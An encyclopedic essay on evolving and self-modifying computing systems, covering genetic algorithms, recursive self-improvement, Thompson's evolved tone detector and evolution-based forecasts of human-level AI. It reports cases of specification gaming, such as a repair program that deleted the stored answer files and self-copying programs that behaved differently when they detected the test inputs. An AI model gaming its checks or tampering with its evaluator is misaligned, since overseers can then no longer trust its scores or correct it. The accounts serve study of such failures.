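# Evolving and self-modifying computing systems: how capable they could become, and how far that can be predicted

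## What is an evolving or self-modifying computing system?

An evolving or self-modifying computing system is one whose design keeps changing after it is switched on. An ordinary computer or program keeps the same design until an engineer makes a new version. In an evolving system, a procedure produces variants of a design, scores them, and makes further variants from the better ones. In a self-modifying system, a program rewrites some of the code or stored values that control what it does. Both kinds of change can happen in any computing substrate (the medium in which a computation runs), whether that is a chip, some other material, a program or a trained neural network. Around 1950, mathematicians were already asking how capable such changes could make a machine, and whether it could reach human intelligence.

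Alan Turing (1950) wanted a program that could pass for a person under questioning, but he estimated that about sixty programmers would need fifty years to write it. He proposed instead writing a smaller program, a "child machine" with little built-in mechanism and a lot of blank storage, and then educating it. He didn't expect the first child machine to be good, so an experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this process to biological evolution. The machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes to it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped the process would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who traces a weakness to its cause can often think of a change that would fix it.

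### An evolutionary search by hand

If a formula replaces the experimenter's judgement, the procedure can run unsupervised. The best-known version is the genetic algorithm, which John Holland first described in the 1960s. It usually keeps a population of candidate solutions, selects the better ones, swaps pieces between them, and makes occasional random changes (Mitchell, 1995, *Genetic Algorithms*).

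*A Genetic Algorithm By Hand* is a teaching exercise small enough to do with pencil and paper. The task is to find the whole number from 0 to 31 with the largest square. The answer is obviously 31, so a reader can check how close a procedure with no built-in knowledge of arithmetic gets to it.

The first step is to encode each candidate as a string of five binary digits, which is enough for any whole number from 0 (00000) to 31 (11111). For example, 01101 stands for 8 + 4 + 1 = 13. Coin tosses generate four starting strings. Each string's score is the square of the number it stands for. A rule that assigns such scores is called a *fitness function*.

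| String | Number | Score | Expected copies | Copies drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01101 | 13 | 169 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 11000 | 24 | 576 | 1.97 | 2 |
| 01000 | 8 | 64 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 10011 | 19 | 361 | 1.23 | 1 |

Selection works like a roulette wheel on which each string has a slot proportional in width to its score. Four spins pick four parents. A string's expected number of copies is its score divided by the average score, 292.5. In this draw, 11000 comes up twice and 01000 does not come up.

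The next step is variation. The algorithm pairs the parents, cuts both strings in each pair at the same place, and swaps the tails. If the cut in 01101 and 11000 falls after the fourth digit, the offspring are 01100 and 11001, or 12 and 25. If the cut in 11000 and 10011 falls after the second digit, the offspring are 11011 and 10000, or 27 and 16. The average score has risen from 292.5 to 438.5 and the best number from 24 to 27. This improvement depended partly on luck. If the cut in the second pair had fallen after the first digit, which is 1 in both, the swap would have returned the same two strings.

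Last, each digit flips with a small probability; Mitchell gives 0.001 as a typical value. Flipping the middle digit of 11011, for example, gives 11111, the best possible string. The new population then replaces the old one and the cycle repeats, typically for 50 to 500 generations, sometimes more.

Selection in this scheme always depends on the rest of the population. The string 11000 scores 576 in any population, but its expected number of copies is 1.97 in the first population and would be about 1.31 in the second. *A genetic algorithm tutorial* (Whitley, 1994) uses "evaluation" for the score itself and "fitness" for the share of offspring a string receives given the current competition. Many writers use the two terms interchangeably.

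Whitley also observes that usually only the encoding and the evaluation depend on the problem, so the rest can be reused for other problems. In Mitchell's example, a robot must get from the entrance of a space to its exit in at most 100 moves. Two binary digits encode each move (forward, backward, left or right), so 200 digits encode a whole route, and the score depends on how near the exit the robot ends up. Five digits would give only 32 strings to try, but 200 digits give 2<sup>200</sup>, which is far too many to try one by one.

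The string can also configure a chip. In a field-programmable gate array, stored digits determine how the chip's logic elements are arranged and wired, so a new string makes a new circuit. Finding circuits this way, by variation and selection instead of by drawing them, is called *evolvable hardware*. The algorithm still cuts, swaps and flips strings as before, but it can't score a circuit with a simple calculation like squaring a number. The experimenter has to simulate the circuit or load it into a real chip and measure the output. Only the properties that the simulator models can affect the score in a simulation, whereas on a real chip any physical quirk of the silicon can, including quirks that engineers avoid. This happened with the tone-detecting circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex in 1996. Measurement also takes time. Whitley calculates that 10,000 evaluations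 at one hour each take over a year, which is only about 50 generations for a population of 200.

### Three degrees of self-change

Strictly speaking, nothing in the squares exercise modified itself. One procedure altered stored strings, and the procedure itself would be unchanged after a thousand generations. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) sorts self-changing software into three degrees by what the change achieves.

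*Self-modification*, in the wider sense, is any change a system makes to its own structure or code, whether or not the change helps. Yampolskiy uses the word only for the most basic form, which improves nothing. For example, some computer viruses rewrite their own code each time they copy themselves so that detection software will not recognise them, but their underlying algorithm stays the same.

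*Self-improvement* makes the system better at its task. Yampolskiy's example is the genetic algorithm, which tunes a program's parameters to a well-understood fitness function. Gains come quickly at first, then shrink as the easy improvements are used up.

*Recursive self-improvement* also makes the system better at finding further improvements. For example, a program that designs AI software could write a successor that is better at designing AI software, which then does the same. Yampolskiy called this purely theoretical in 2015. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) adopt his three levels and still judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached this third level. Their test is whether the mechanism that makes the improvements has itself improved.

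A system that buys more memory gets faster, but Yampolskiy does not count this as recursive self-improvement; the system would have to engineer a faster kind of memory. Applying a program to itself is not enough either. His example is an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster, applied to its own source code. The first pass might yield a gain of 20% and the second 3% (the figures are illustrative), and after a few more the gain is zero. The gains stop because each pass makes the compiler faster at finding the same optimisations but no better at finding new ones.

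People and AI programs can also build the next AI program together. Yampolskiy classes this mixed case as *indirect* recursive improvement, and he hesitates to call it self-improvement at all as long as the people involved stay unchanged. Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research apply to this mixed case.

### Von Neumann's threshold

Recursive self-improvement requires a machine to produce something more capable than itself, and it is not obvious that one can. John von Neumann discussed this question in lectures in December 1949, which Arthur Burks edited and published in 1966 as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. Two opposite answers seemed evident to him. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and an automaton that builds another must contain a full description of it as well as rules for assembling it, so complexity should fall with each generation. But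 today's organisms descend from much simpler ones, which suggests that complexity can also increase.

Von Neumann proposed a critical level of complexity, below which automata can build only automata simpler than themselves. Above it, they can build others of equal or greater complexity, and the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive". By complexity, which he preferred to call "complication", he meant an object's ability to do difficult and involved things. He guessed that the threshold lay in the millions of parts for automata built from one or two dozen kinds of simple part. He admitted that he had no good estimate, and that the idea would stay vague until someone defined complication properly.

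He had a design on paper, with three units. Unit A builds any machine whose description it receives, unit B copies descriptions, and unit C controls the other two. C makes B produce two copies of the description, then makes A build the machine from one of them, which A uses up. C then attaches the remaining copy to the new machine and releases both. If the description is of A, B and C themselves, the result is a second A, B and C with their own description, which together can repeat the process, although none of the three units can reproduce alone.

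This shows that complexity need not fall from parent to offspring, but the case that it can rise is weaker. Von Neumann could add a further unit D to the description, and the offspring would then have a D that the parent lacked. But the description of D already existed, and he counted a description as at least as complex as the thing it describes. Random mutation of the description is one possible source of a new and better D, though he left open whether machines could evolve towards greater efficiency, because he lacked a sharp enough definition of efficiency. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* later proved that, for one precise measure of reproductive capability, descendants in most cases rank below their parents and a threshold exists. This supports the general form of his conjecture, but his figure of millions of parts remains a guess.

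Zhang and his co-authors hypothesize that the threshold also applies to language models. They have no single measure of a model's complexity either, so they ask whether a system can form and use a sufficiently complete description of the part of itself that it is improving. They find no evidence that current models can do this.

### What changes and what stays fixed

If a random change to the description in von Neumann's machine falls in the part that describes D, the offspring has an altered D and passes it on. A change in the part that describes A, B or C makes the next generation sterile. No rule protects A, B and C from change, but a lineage lasts only if they keep working.

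Every system of this sort has a part that changes and a part that stays fixed. In the squares exercise, the digits change, while the encoding, the roulette wheel and the fitness function do not. In an evolved chip, the configuration changes but the silicon does not. Turing gave a general reason for this division. He wrote that a learning machine seems paradoxical because a machine's rules should describe completely how it will react whatever happens to it, and so can never change. He answered that learning changes lesser rules, which have "only an ephemeral validity", while permanent rules govern how those change. He compared this arrangement to the Constitution of the United States.

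The designer decides which parts of a system can change and which stay fixed. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement for AI models, in which training sets the model's parameters and they stay frozen once the model is in use. Newer methods let parts of the system change during use: the prompt, an external memory, small add-on sets of weights, or in some cases all the parameters.

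Often the fixed part is the *evaluator*, meaning whatever judges a proposed change, such as a fitness function, a proof checker, a test suite, another model or a person. In the Gödel machine, a theoretical design in which a program may rewrite any part of its own code, the evaluator is a formal proof that the rewrite is beneficial. A practical reason to keep the evaluator fixed is that changing it could raise scores without improving the results. If a mutation in the squares exercise could alter the scoring rule so that every string received a million points, scores would jump, but the search for larger numbers would stop.

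Zhang and colleagues point out that the Darwin Gödel Machine, a recent system that rewrites its own program code, still depends on outside benchmarks and human-written criteria. They also describe a 2026 successor, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluators evolve alongside the programs they evaluate. Turing's argument implies that a fixed procedure must still govern how those evaluators change. Yampolskiy leaves open whether a recursively self-improving system would need permanently unchanged sections, such as its encoded goals or its verification module.

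### Ceiling, pace and behaviour

*Human-level intelligence* means performance equal to that of skilled people across almost all intellectual tasks. Turing described something close to this when he hoped that machines would one day compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields". *Superintelligence* means performance far above the best people across almost all intellectual tasks. The statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" similarly in the 1960s, in the essay that introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion. The words "almost all" matter in both definitions because ranking programs with different strengths on a single scale of intelligence requires deciding how much each task counts. Yampolskiy, for example, asks how one would rank two programs if one is better at chess and the other at poker.

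A forecast about a self-changing system can be about its *ceiling*, the highest ability it can reach; its *pace*, how long it takes to get there; or its *behaviour*, the particular things it does on the way and afterwards.

Even in a small case, we can know a system's ceiling without being able to predict how fast the system will reach it. In the squares exercise, the ceiling is known to be 31 before the first coin toss. But at a mutation rate of one in a thousand, the flip that turns 11011 into 11111 may come in the next generation or not for hundreds, unless a lucky series of swaps produces 11111 first. For intelligence in general, nobody knows the ceiling either, and Yampolskiy treats whether an upper bound exists and how fast systems would approach it as separate open problems.

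Behaviour can remain unknown even when level and pace are known. Many different routes may bring Mitchell's robot to the exit within 100 moves, and all of them earn the maximum score, so the score does not determine which one the search will find. Mitchell notes that changing only the random numbers will generally change the details of a run, which is why researchers report averages over many runs. She mentions two statistics, the best fitness reached, which measures level, and the generation at which it appeared, which measures pace.

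Turing also expected the teacher of his child machine to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, though still able to predict its behavior to some extent. On the Manchester computer, he had set up a program that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. The program had almost no ability, but Turing defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to a number they had not yet tried.

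## What has artificial evolution produced in chips and programs?

The best-known product of evolvable hardware is Adrian Thompson's tone detector, which performs a simple task in a way that nobody has fully explained. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) presents it as the first circuit evolved directly on a field-programmable gate array. Thompson tested every candidate on a real chip rather than in simulation.

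### Thompson's tone detector

The chip, a Xilinx XC6216, has 64 × 64 cells, and Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of it. Each cell computes a logical function of its inputs and connects to its four neighbours. Eighteen stored bits determine what a cell computes and what it sends in each direction, so 1,800 bits describe the whole corner. No setting of these bits could damage the chip, so the algorithm could try any setting.

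The input was a square wave, a voltage that jumps back and forth between high and low, at either 1 kHz or 10 kHz. The output had to stay at 5 volts for one tone and at 0 volts for the other. A circuit with a clock could do this easily by timing the input, but Thompson allowed no clock and no components outside the chip. A cell responds in under five nanoseconds, whereas one cycle of the slower tone lasts a million nanoseconds, and many people thought that 100 such cells couldn't tell the tones apart.

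The algorithm was fairly conventional. It started from 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. In each generation, the best string survived unchanged, and offspring of parents chosen by rank filled the other 49 places. The top string was expected to leave twice as many offspring as the middle one. Parents swapped the ends of their strings with a probability of 0.7, and mutation flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each new string.

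To score a circuit, Thompson's equipment played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and added up the output voltage over each burst. The score was

score = (1/10) × | k<sub>1</sub> × (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − k<sub>2</sub> × (sum of the 10 kHz readings) |

where k<sub>1</sub> is about 1/30,731 and k<sub>2</sub> about 1/30,528. A circuit scores well if its average output differs a lot between the tones, and because of the absolute value it doesn't matter which tone gives the high output. The two constants look like a fussy detail, but the experiment depended on them. Thompson tuned them so that a circuit that merely passed its input to its output would score zero. With equal constants, small measurement effects gave these useless circuits a positive score and the search never got past them. Earlier experiments, which checked only whether the output was above or below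 the threshold between logical 0 and 1, had failed altogether. The score had to give credit for very small improvements.

The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best circuit was mostly copying its input. By generation 1,400, the output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other. Thompson says the waveforms at generation 2,550 would look absurd to a digital designer. The chip's logic gates are small groups of transistors with high amplification, and they act as gates only if an engineer follows certain rules. The algorithm did not have to follow those rules, and its circuit used the transistors as continuous, analogue parts. The last stray spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100, and the next thousand or so generations brought no visible change.

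Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. Tracing the wires back from the output ruled out about half of the hundred. Next, he froze cells at constant values, one after another, leaving each frozen if the circuit's score did not drop. This left 32 cells, some of which had no connected path to the output. Freezing most of these unconnected cells had only a small effect, such as a few stray pulses, but freezing one of them badly disrupted the circuit, even though the signal it computed was not sent anywhere. Thompson suspected that the unconnected cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling.

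When he later probed the circuit as it ran, he found that all the activity he could measure stopped about 20 nanoseconds into each high half of the input wave. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the end of that half, the output depended on how long it had lasted. Something on the chip was tracking the time while every part he could measure was inactive. The unconnected cells lay along important signal paths, where they probably altered the delays. Neither a simulation of the circuit nor a copy built from separate components worked. The timing may depend on stray capacitance, an unintended storage of electric charge in the chip, but this remains a guess.

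A circuit that depends on such effects is sensitive to its surroundings. During evolution the chip had stayed within about five degrees of 31°C, and the final circuit worked perfectly over that range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time. When he opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening and the chip cooled to 23.5°C, the output for the 1 kHz tone began to jump to 5 volts. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand anecdotes from the field, says that the circuit worked only in the temperature conditions of the lab. This is roughly right, but Thompson's measurements show that errors appeared gradually outside a ten-degree range.

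Thompson also loaded the final population into a different corner of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%, but another circuit in the population scored within 0.1% of perfect, and 100 more generations restored perfect behaviour. Performance dropped on a second, nominally identical chip too. He proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that no circuit could score well by relying on the quirks of a single chip. An alternative is to evolve the circuit again when conditions change. Tech Briefs describes a simulation at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in which a simple logic gate, evolved at 27°C, deteriorated at 180°C, and a further round of evolution largely restored it.

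### The evolved radio and Pask's ear

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a case where the unexpected physics was in the room, rather than inside the chip as in Thompson's experiment. Paul Layzell had built a board on which software-controlled switches could connect transistors in any combination. He wanted ten transistors to oscillate at 25 kHz without the capacitors that engineers normally use for timing. A random network of transistors almost never oscillates, and preliminary runs that rewarded only oscillation failed. He therefore also rewarded the strength of the output, even if it was just noise.

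Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their signals were weak and wandered in frequency. These circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers rather than oscillating, with the tracks of the circuit board serving as an aerial. The waves happened to stay steady during the two milliseconds of sampling. Layzell had rewarded strong output as a first step towards oscillation, but amplifying the radio waves also raised a circuit's score.

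Other circuits depended on the equipment around them. One group of them worked only when an oscilloscope was plugged in, because current leaked through it to ground. Some oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Replacing the transistors in a successful oscillator with nominally identical ones changed its frequency by as much as 30%. These circuits were evidently less portable than Thompson's, and Bird and Layzell accept that poor generalisation is a drawback of letting the search use everything available to it.

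They argue that the radio is important because nobody had listed radio reception as an option. A simulated search can use only what the programmer modelled, so it cannot evolve a sensor for anything left out. This is still a practical limitation. According to *Metasensor* (2024), a proposal for evolving sensors in robotics, evolving sensors usually means choosing a combination from the designer's own library.

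Bird and Layzell knew of only one earlier device that had built its own sensors in this way, an electrochemical one made by the cybernetician Gordon Pask in 1958. Pask put platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed a limited current through them. Iron threads grew where the most current flowed and dissolved where it stopped, so they competed for current. Pask rewarded useful behaviour by increasing the total supply. The growth also responded to vibration, temperature, chemistry and magnetic fields, so any of these could become an input. In about half a day he trained one dish to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone. He grew others that responded to magnetism or acidity.

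Pask's dish worked through growth, decay and reward, with no string of digits and no stored population. It shows that a computing substrate can form new structure without anything resembling a program. The abilities it acquired were very simple, though. It could tell two tones apart, which is about what Thompson's chip could do nearly forty years later.

### The ST5 antenna

The best example of a useful evolved design came from almost the opposite approach, using an accurate simulator and a tight specification. NASA's Space Technology 5 mission needed antennas for three satellites, each about half a metre across. An antenna had to fit in a cylinder about 15 cm high and wide, weigh under 165 grams, and send enough power in the required directions at one frequency while receiving well at another. Linden, Hornby and colleagues evolved small programs of construction commands, such as "add a wire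 of this length" and "rotate by this angle". Each program built one arm, which the software copied three times to make a four-armed antenna. The score combined the antenna's gain (how strongly it radiates in each direction) with how well it matched the electronics that would drive it. SpaceNews reported that the initial design took about ten hours of computing.

While the resulting antenna was being tested, NASA moved the mission to a lower orbit, where the antenna would also have to radiate upwards. A four-armed design can't do this, because its symmetry cancels the signal straight overhead. The engineers switched to a single unbranched arm, changed how they scored designs, and had a new prototype within a month. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, a short NASA summary, adds that two different evolutionary algorithms each produced a design and NASA approved one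 of them. That antenna went into orbit on 22 March 2006 as the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

In tests on a model of the satellite, two conventional antennas from a contractor reached 38% efficiency, one conventional and one evolved antenna together reached 80%, and two evolved antennas reached 93%. The evolved antenna took about three person-months of work, compared with five for the conventional one. It clearly outperformed one contractor's design, but the method searched only the classes of design that engineers had chosen. When the four-armed class became useless, people had to notice and choose another. Linden and colleagues say that the approach suits fields with fast and accurate simulators.

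### Why selection finds unintended solutions

The only feedback an evolutionary algorithm gets is the score. It keeps a design that scores well whether the score comes from good engineering, a stray capacitance or a mistake in the test. The designer's idea of how the solution should work has no effect unless it is built into the encoding or the score. The solution can therefore depend on any property of the medium that affects the score, including properties missing from the designer's model.

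The same thing happens in software, where the medium is a simulator or a test suite. Lehman and colleagues describe how Karl Sims tried in 1994 to evolve simulated creatures that could move across the ground, scoring each by its average speed over ten seconds. He hoped for legs or snake-like motion, but the creatures that evolved were tall and rigid and fell over, some somersaulting for extra distance. Sims had to let each body settle before he began measuring. When he evolved swimmers, some gained speed by twitching small body parts very fast, because errors in the simulator's arithmetic accumulated during fast motion and gave them free energy.

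GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving them, scores each candidate by how many tests it passes. In one trial, the faulty program was meant to sort lists, and the tests checked whether its output was in order. The evolved "repair" always returned an empty list, which passed because it contains nothing out of order. In another trial, the score compared a program's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted those files when it ran, and it and the other candidates then received perfect scores. This shows that changes to an evaluator can raise scores without improving results, even when nobody has deliberately given the programs access to the scoring.

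In a third case, Charles Ofria wanted to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy faster, so he tested each mutant separately and removed any that copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds held steady for a while and then rose again. The test always used the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs and to copy quickly otherwise. Ofria made the test inputs as random as the normal ones, but programs then evolved that only sometimes did the tasks that raised their copying speed, so some of them passed the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent in the main population.

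Unintended solutions also win because more strings produce them. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. The textbook design turns slightly left or right as the light moves, but it needs finely balanced settings. Many of the evolved robots instead approached by spinning in loops. A far larger range of settings produces this behaviour, so a random search is more likely to find it. Spinning also kept working at higher speeds and was less affected by differences between robots, although it looks wasteful.

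It is hard to tell from these anecdotes how common such outcomes are. The organisers asked researchers for surprising stories, received 90, and published 32, so runs in which nothing unexpected happened were left out. Lehman and colleagues believe that most practitioners have met cases like these, and suggest a survey to find out how many have. However, a few well-documented cases are enough to show that selection can use a property nobody thought of.

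### Tierra and Avida

In all these experiments a person chose the goal. Thomas Ray, a biologist, built a digital world called Tierra around 1990 to see what would evolve without one. His organisms were short machine-code programs that copied themselves. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* compares processor time to energy and memory to raw material. Ray deliberately made copying unreliable so that the programs would mutate, and the system removed the oldest programs and those that made the most errors. Tierra had no fitness function, but programs that copied themselves faster left more descendants.

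Ray expected to tinker for years, but complex interactions appeared the first time Tierra ran without crashing. A program in Tierra finds its own subroutines by searching for a matching pattern of code, and it can find the match in a nearby program. Some programs evolved into parasites that had lost their copying routine and ran a neighbour's instead, so they were shorter and took less processor time to copy. Hosts evolved with code that parasites couldn't match, and later programs captured the parasites' processor time. Ray's original program had 80 instructions, and one descendant needed only 22 and reproduced almost six times as fast, according to the University of Delaware's Messenger. Ray told the Messenger that he hadn't expected Tierra to produce so many different types.

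*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* argues that evolving machine code should be able to generate any level of complexity, because sets of machine instructions like Tierra's can carry out any computation. The premise is sound, but it shows only that a string of instructions exists for every computable ability, not that selection will ever reach it. Tierra provides little evidence that it will. Its most successful program had only 22 instructions, because selection favored fast copying and short programs can be copied faster.

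In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida, another world of self-copying programs, to test directly what selection needs to produce something complex. Programs in Avida earn extra processor time by computing certain logical functions. The hardest, EQU, compares two 32-bit numbers and outputs a 1 wherever their digits agree and a 0 elsewhere. For example, 1100 and 1010 give 1001 because only their first and last digits agree. A program can build EQU from the simpler functions AND, OR and NOT, since two digits agree if both are 1 or neither is.

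The starting program could only copy itself. EQU earned the largest reward, and simpler functions earned smaller ones. As Lehman and colleagues recount, EQU evolved in about half of the populations, by a different route each time, and the programs used from 17 to 43 instructions to perform it. Some of the steps were harmful when they occurred. In two cases, a mutation halved the program's fitness but allowed a later mutation to complete EQU.

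In the control runs, which rewarded EQU but none of the simpler functions, EQU never appeared. Friedman (2004), in a review written for a university course, identifies this comparison as the support for the paper's claim that complex features generally evolve by modifying existing ones. Programs could reach EQU by mutation in both versions, but selection did not favor the half-finished parts in the control runs. Thompson and Layzell had the same problem, and neither got a result until he changed the score to reward partial progress.

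Critics of such experiments can fairly say that Lenski's team arranged the intermediate steps by choosing simpler functions that combine into EQU and rewarding each one. The result shows that selection can assemble a complex function when intermediate steps are rewarded, but not how often that would happen in an environment nobody designed.

### Why evolved circuits stayed small

Thompson's algorithm tested 50 circuits in each of 5,000 generations, or 250,000 in total. At five seconds each, the tests took about two weeks, and the rest of the computation took almost no time. With ten-minute tests, the same number would have taken nearly five years. Testing circuits on several chips in parallel reduces the time, as does choosing tasks that finish quickly, such as high-speed signal processing. But the algorithm can select only for what a circuit does during its test. A circuit that fails once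 a month will usually pass a five-second test, and checking for such failures takes months.

Encoding is another obstacle. Describing the whole of Thompson's chip the way he described one corner would take 73,728 bits instead of 1,800. A mutation changes one bit of one cell, so if a design needed the same improvement in forty places, the algorithm would have to find it forty times. Engineers avoid this by dividing a system into reusable modules and restricting how they interact. Thompson's encoding did not favour modules, and he was not surprised that none appeared. The freedom that let his circuit work with 32 cells also makes such circuits hard to extend, because any new part may disturb delays that the old parts depend on. The encoding of the ST5 antenna used a simple form of reuse, copying one arm four times, but the engineers had specified the copying themselves.

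Xilinx discontinued the XC6216's family of chips not long after Thompson's experiment, so other researchers lost a device well suited to this work. Thompson's own plan for sturdier circuits needed about ten such chips, each from a different batch.

Some recent systems reduce part of the difficulty by using a language model to propose changes to program code. They include the Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025. The model can change many lines together and tends to propose code that runs, which random flips rarely produce. These systems must still test each change, and they have done best on problems where a computer can score an answer quickly.

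### Why digital worlds level off

Open-ended evolution is evolution that keeps producing new and more complex things. Simulated worlds like Tierra have tended to produce a burst of new types and then variations on them, although Tierra seemed open-ended at first. There are theorems about what open-ended evolution would require, but the practical reasons why this happens are easier to see.

One is that the environment runs out of things to reward. In the 2003 experiment, EQU was the most complex function rewarded, so a program that could perform every function on the list gained nothing from an additional one. Tierra rewarded only copying. In nature, as Lehman and colleagues point out, one species often creates opportunities for others, as prey does for predators. Parasites in Tierra did this on a small scale. But programs in such a world have little to interact with except memory, processor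 time and each other, and these offer fewer opportunities than an animal meets in a forest.

Populations can also lose their ability to change. Evolved computer programs often fill up with junk code that does nothing, because mutations in junk are harmless and programs with more of it are more likely to have working offspring. As the junk builds up, fewer mutations alter anything useful. In one experiment, researchers let a digital population evolve its own mutation rate, expecting better results, but the rate fell to zero. Most mutations are harmful, so programs that mutated less did better in the short run, until the population could no longer evolve.

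This last result bears on recursive self-improvement because the system controlled part of the procedure that improved it. Selection favored immediate success, which shut the procedure down. Lehman and colleagues note that the problem disappears when selection isn't forced to focus on short-term gains, so it isn't inevitable. But evidently a system that controls its own means of improvement won't necessarily make them better.

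### Unforeseen methods and unforeseen ability

The experiments give much stronger evidence that evolved systems surprise the people who build them than that the abilities of such systems are unpredictable and might go very high. Thompson could not have predicted how his circuit would work, and years later he still couldn't fully explain it. But it did exactly what he had asked for. It also handled some frequencies it had never been exposed to, with its output staying at 5 volts for everything he tried from 4.5 kHz up and at 0 volts from 1.6 kHz down. That is a useful margin for error, but the circuit showed no sign of being able to do a second task.

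Some surprises were about how well a system could perform, so the line between predicting performance and predicting method is not so neat. Many people had thought that Thompson's task was impossible with the parts he allowed. Antoine Cully's team had an algorithm search for the fastest walk for a simulated six-legged robot at every combination of foot contact, and assumed that no walk was possible without any foot touching the ground. The algorithm found one in which the robot flipped over and walked on its elbows. In cases like these, experts underestimated what a body or chip could do because their model of it left something out. Such omissions can make forecasts of the best possible performance too low, as well as making forecasts of the method wrong.

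But the mistake was about whether a particular device could do a particular task, so it is little evidence of how far ability in general might rise. Some of the apparent gains were also not real. One evolved lens system beat the best earlier designs by a factor of two, but only by including a lens more than 20 metres thick. The evolved radio acquired a sense that nobody had specified, which is closer to an unforeseen ability, but it was no better at the task Layzell had set.

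Tierra comes closest to a counterexample, since nobody had set out to produce parasites, but the new abilities that evolved there were all ways of getting copied. An unforeseen level of general ability would require selection for one narrow thing to produce competence at many others. No chip or digital world described here has done that, though all of them were small and ran for weeks at most, and they were held back by limited resources and design choices, not by any proven limit. Biological evolution is the only process known to have produced general intelligence from selection for reproduction, and it ran for billions of years across a whole planet.

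## Does the evolution of the human brain show that machines can get there?

Many people have argued that since evolution produced human intelligence, engineers should be able to do the same. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the situation to flight in the 1970s. Birds, bats and insects proved that things heavier than air could fly long before people managed it. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), gave a version that Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, reduce to two premises:

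1. Evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means.
2. If evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

A brain is a physical object that weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on roughly 20 watts, so human-level ability is physically possible. This is good evidence that machines could reach it. To disagree, a critic would have to say that some property of living tissue matters and that no machine could have it. To judge whether machines will get there "before long", we also need to know how hard the problem was for evolution and how engineers compare with evolution at solving it.

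Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two ways of filling this gap. The first is to argue that a blind process solved the problem, so it can't be extremely difficult, and clever engineers will solve it too. They point out that this needs an independent reason for optimism about engineers, and that anyone optimistic enough wouldn't need the evidence from evolution. The second is to argue that computers will soon be fast enough to rerun evolution as a genetic algorithm. Both arguments assume that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve.

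### The cost of rerunning evolution

Engineers wouldn't have to repeat all of evolution. They already have electricity, for example, so they needn't reinvent the chemistry that powers a cell. Shulman and Bostrom therefore count only the time since nervous systems appeared, less than a billion years. They assume that most of the computation would go into scoring candidate brains, because that plausibly means simulating each one while it grows, learns and acts.

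They estimate that about 10<sup>19</sup> insects are alive at any time. If each has 100,000 neurons, like a fruit fly, that makes 10<sup>24</sup> neurons, which they multiply by ten to cover all other animals. Simulating a neuron takes from about one arithmetic operation per second, for very abstract models, to about ten billion, for the most detailed ones. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the simulation must also run a billion times faster than evolution did.

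| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons alive at one time | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Operations per second for each neuron | 1 | 10<sup>10</sup> |
| Speed-up | 10<sup>9</sup> | 10<sup>9</sup> |
| Operations per second needed | 10<sup>34</sup> | 10<sup>44</sup> |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup>, but their low inputs multiply to 10<sup>34</sup>. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote reached 10<sup>16</sup>. Ordinary computers were getting ten times faster every 6.7 years, and a century at that rate would multiply their speed by about 10<sup>15</sup>. The same gain for the supercomputer would roughly reach the low figure they printed but fall short of the corrected one by a factor of a thousand, so the error doesn't weaken their conclusion that straightforward simulation is far out of reach.

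An engineer could be much less wasteful than nature. Natural selection isn't directed at intelligence, which uses energy, slows growth and brings little benefit where animals die young. Much of the selection goes into contests between parasites and immune systems, and the same lethal mutations keep recurring. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding such waste would reduce the computation needed by many factors of ten, but they can't say whether it would be 5, 10 or 25. Their figures also leave out the computation needed to simulate bodies and a world to live in. Using real robots would avoid simulating a world, but robots have to be tested in real time, as Thompson's circuits were, and Shulman and Bostrom estimate that this might take millions of years.

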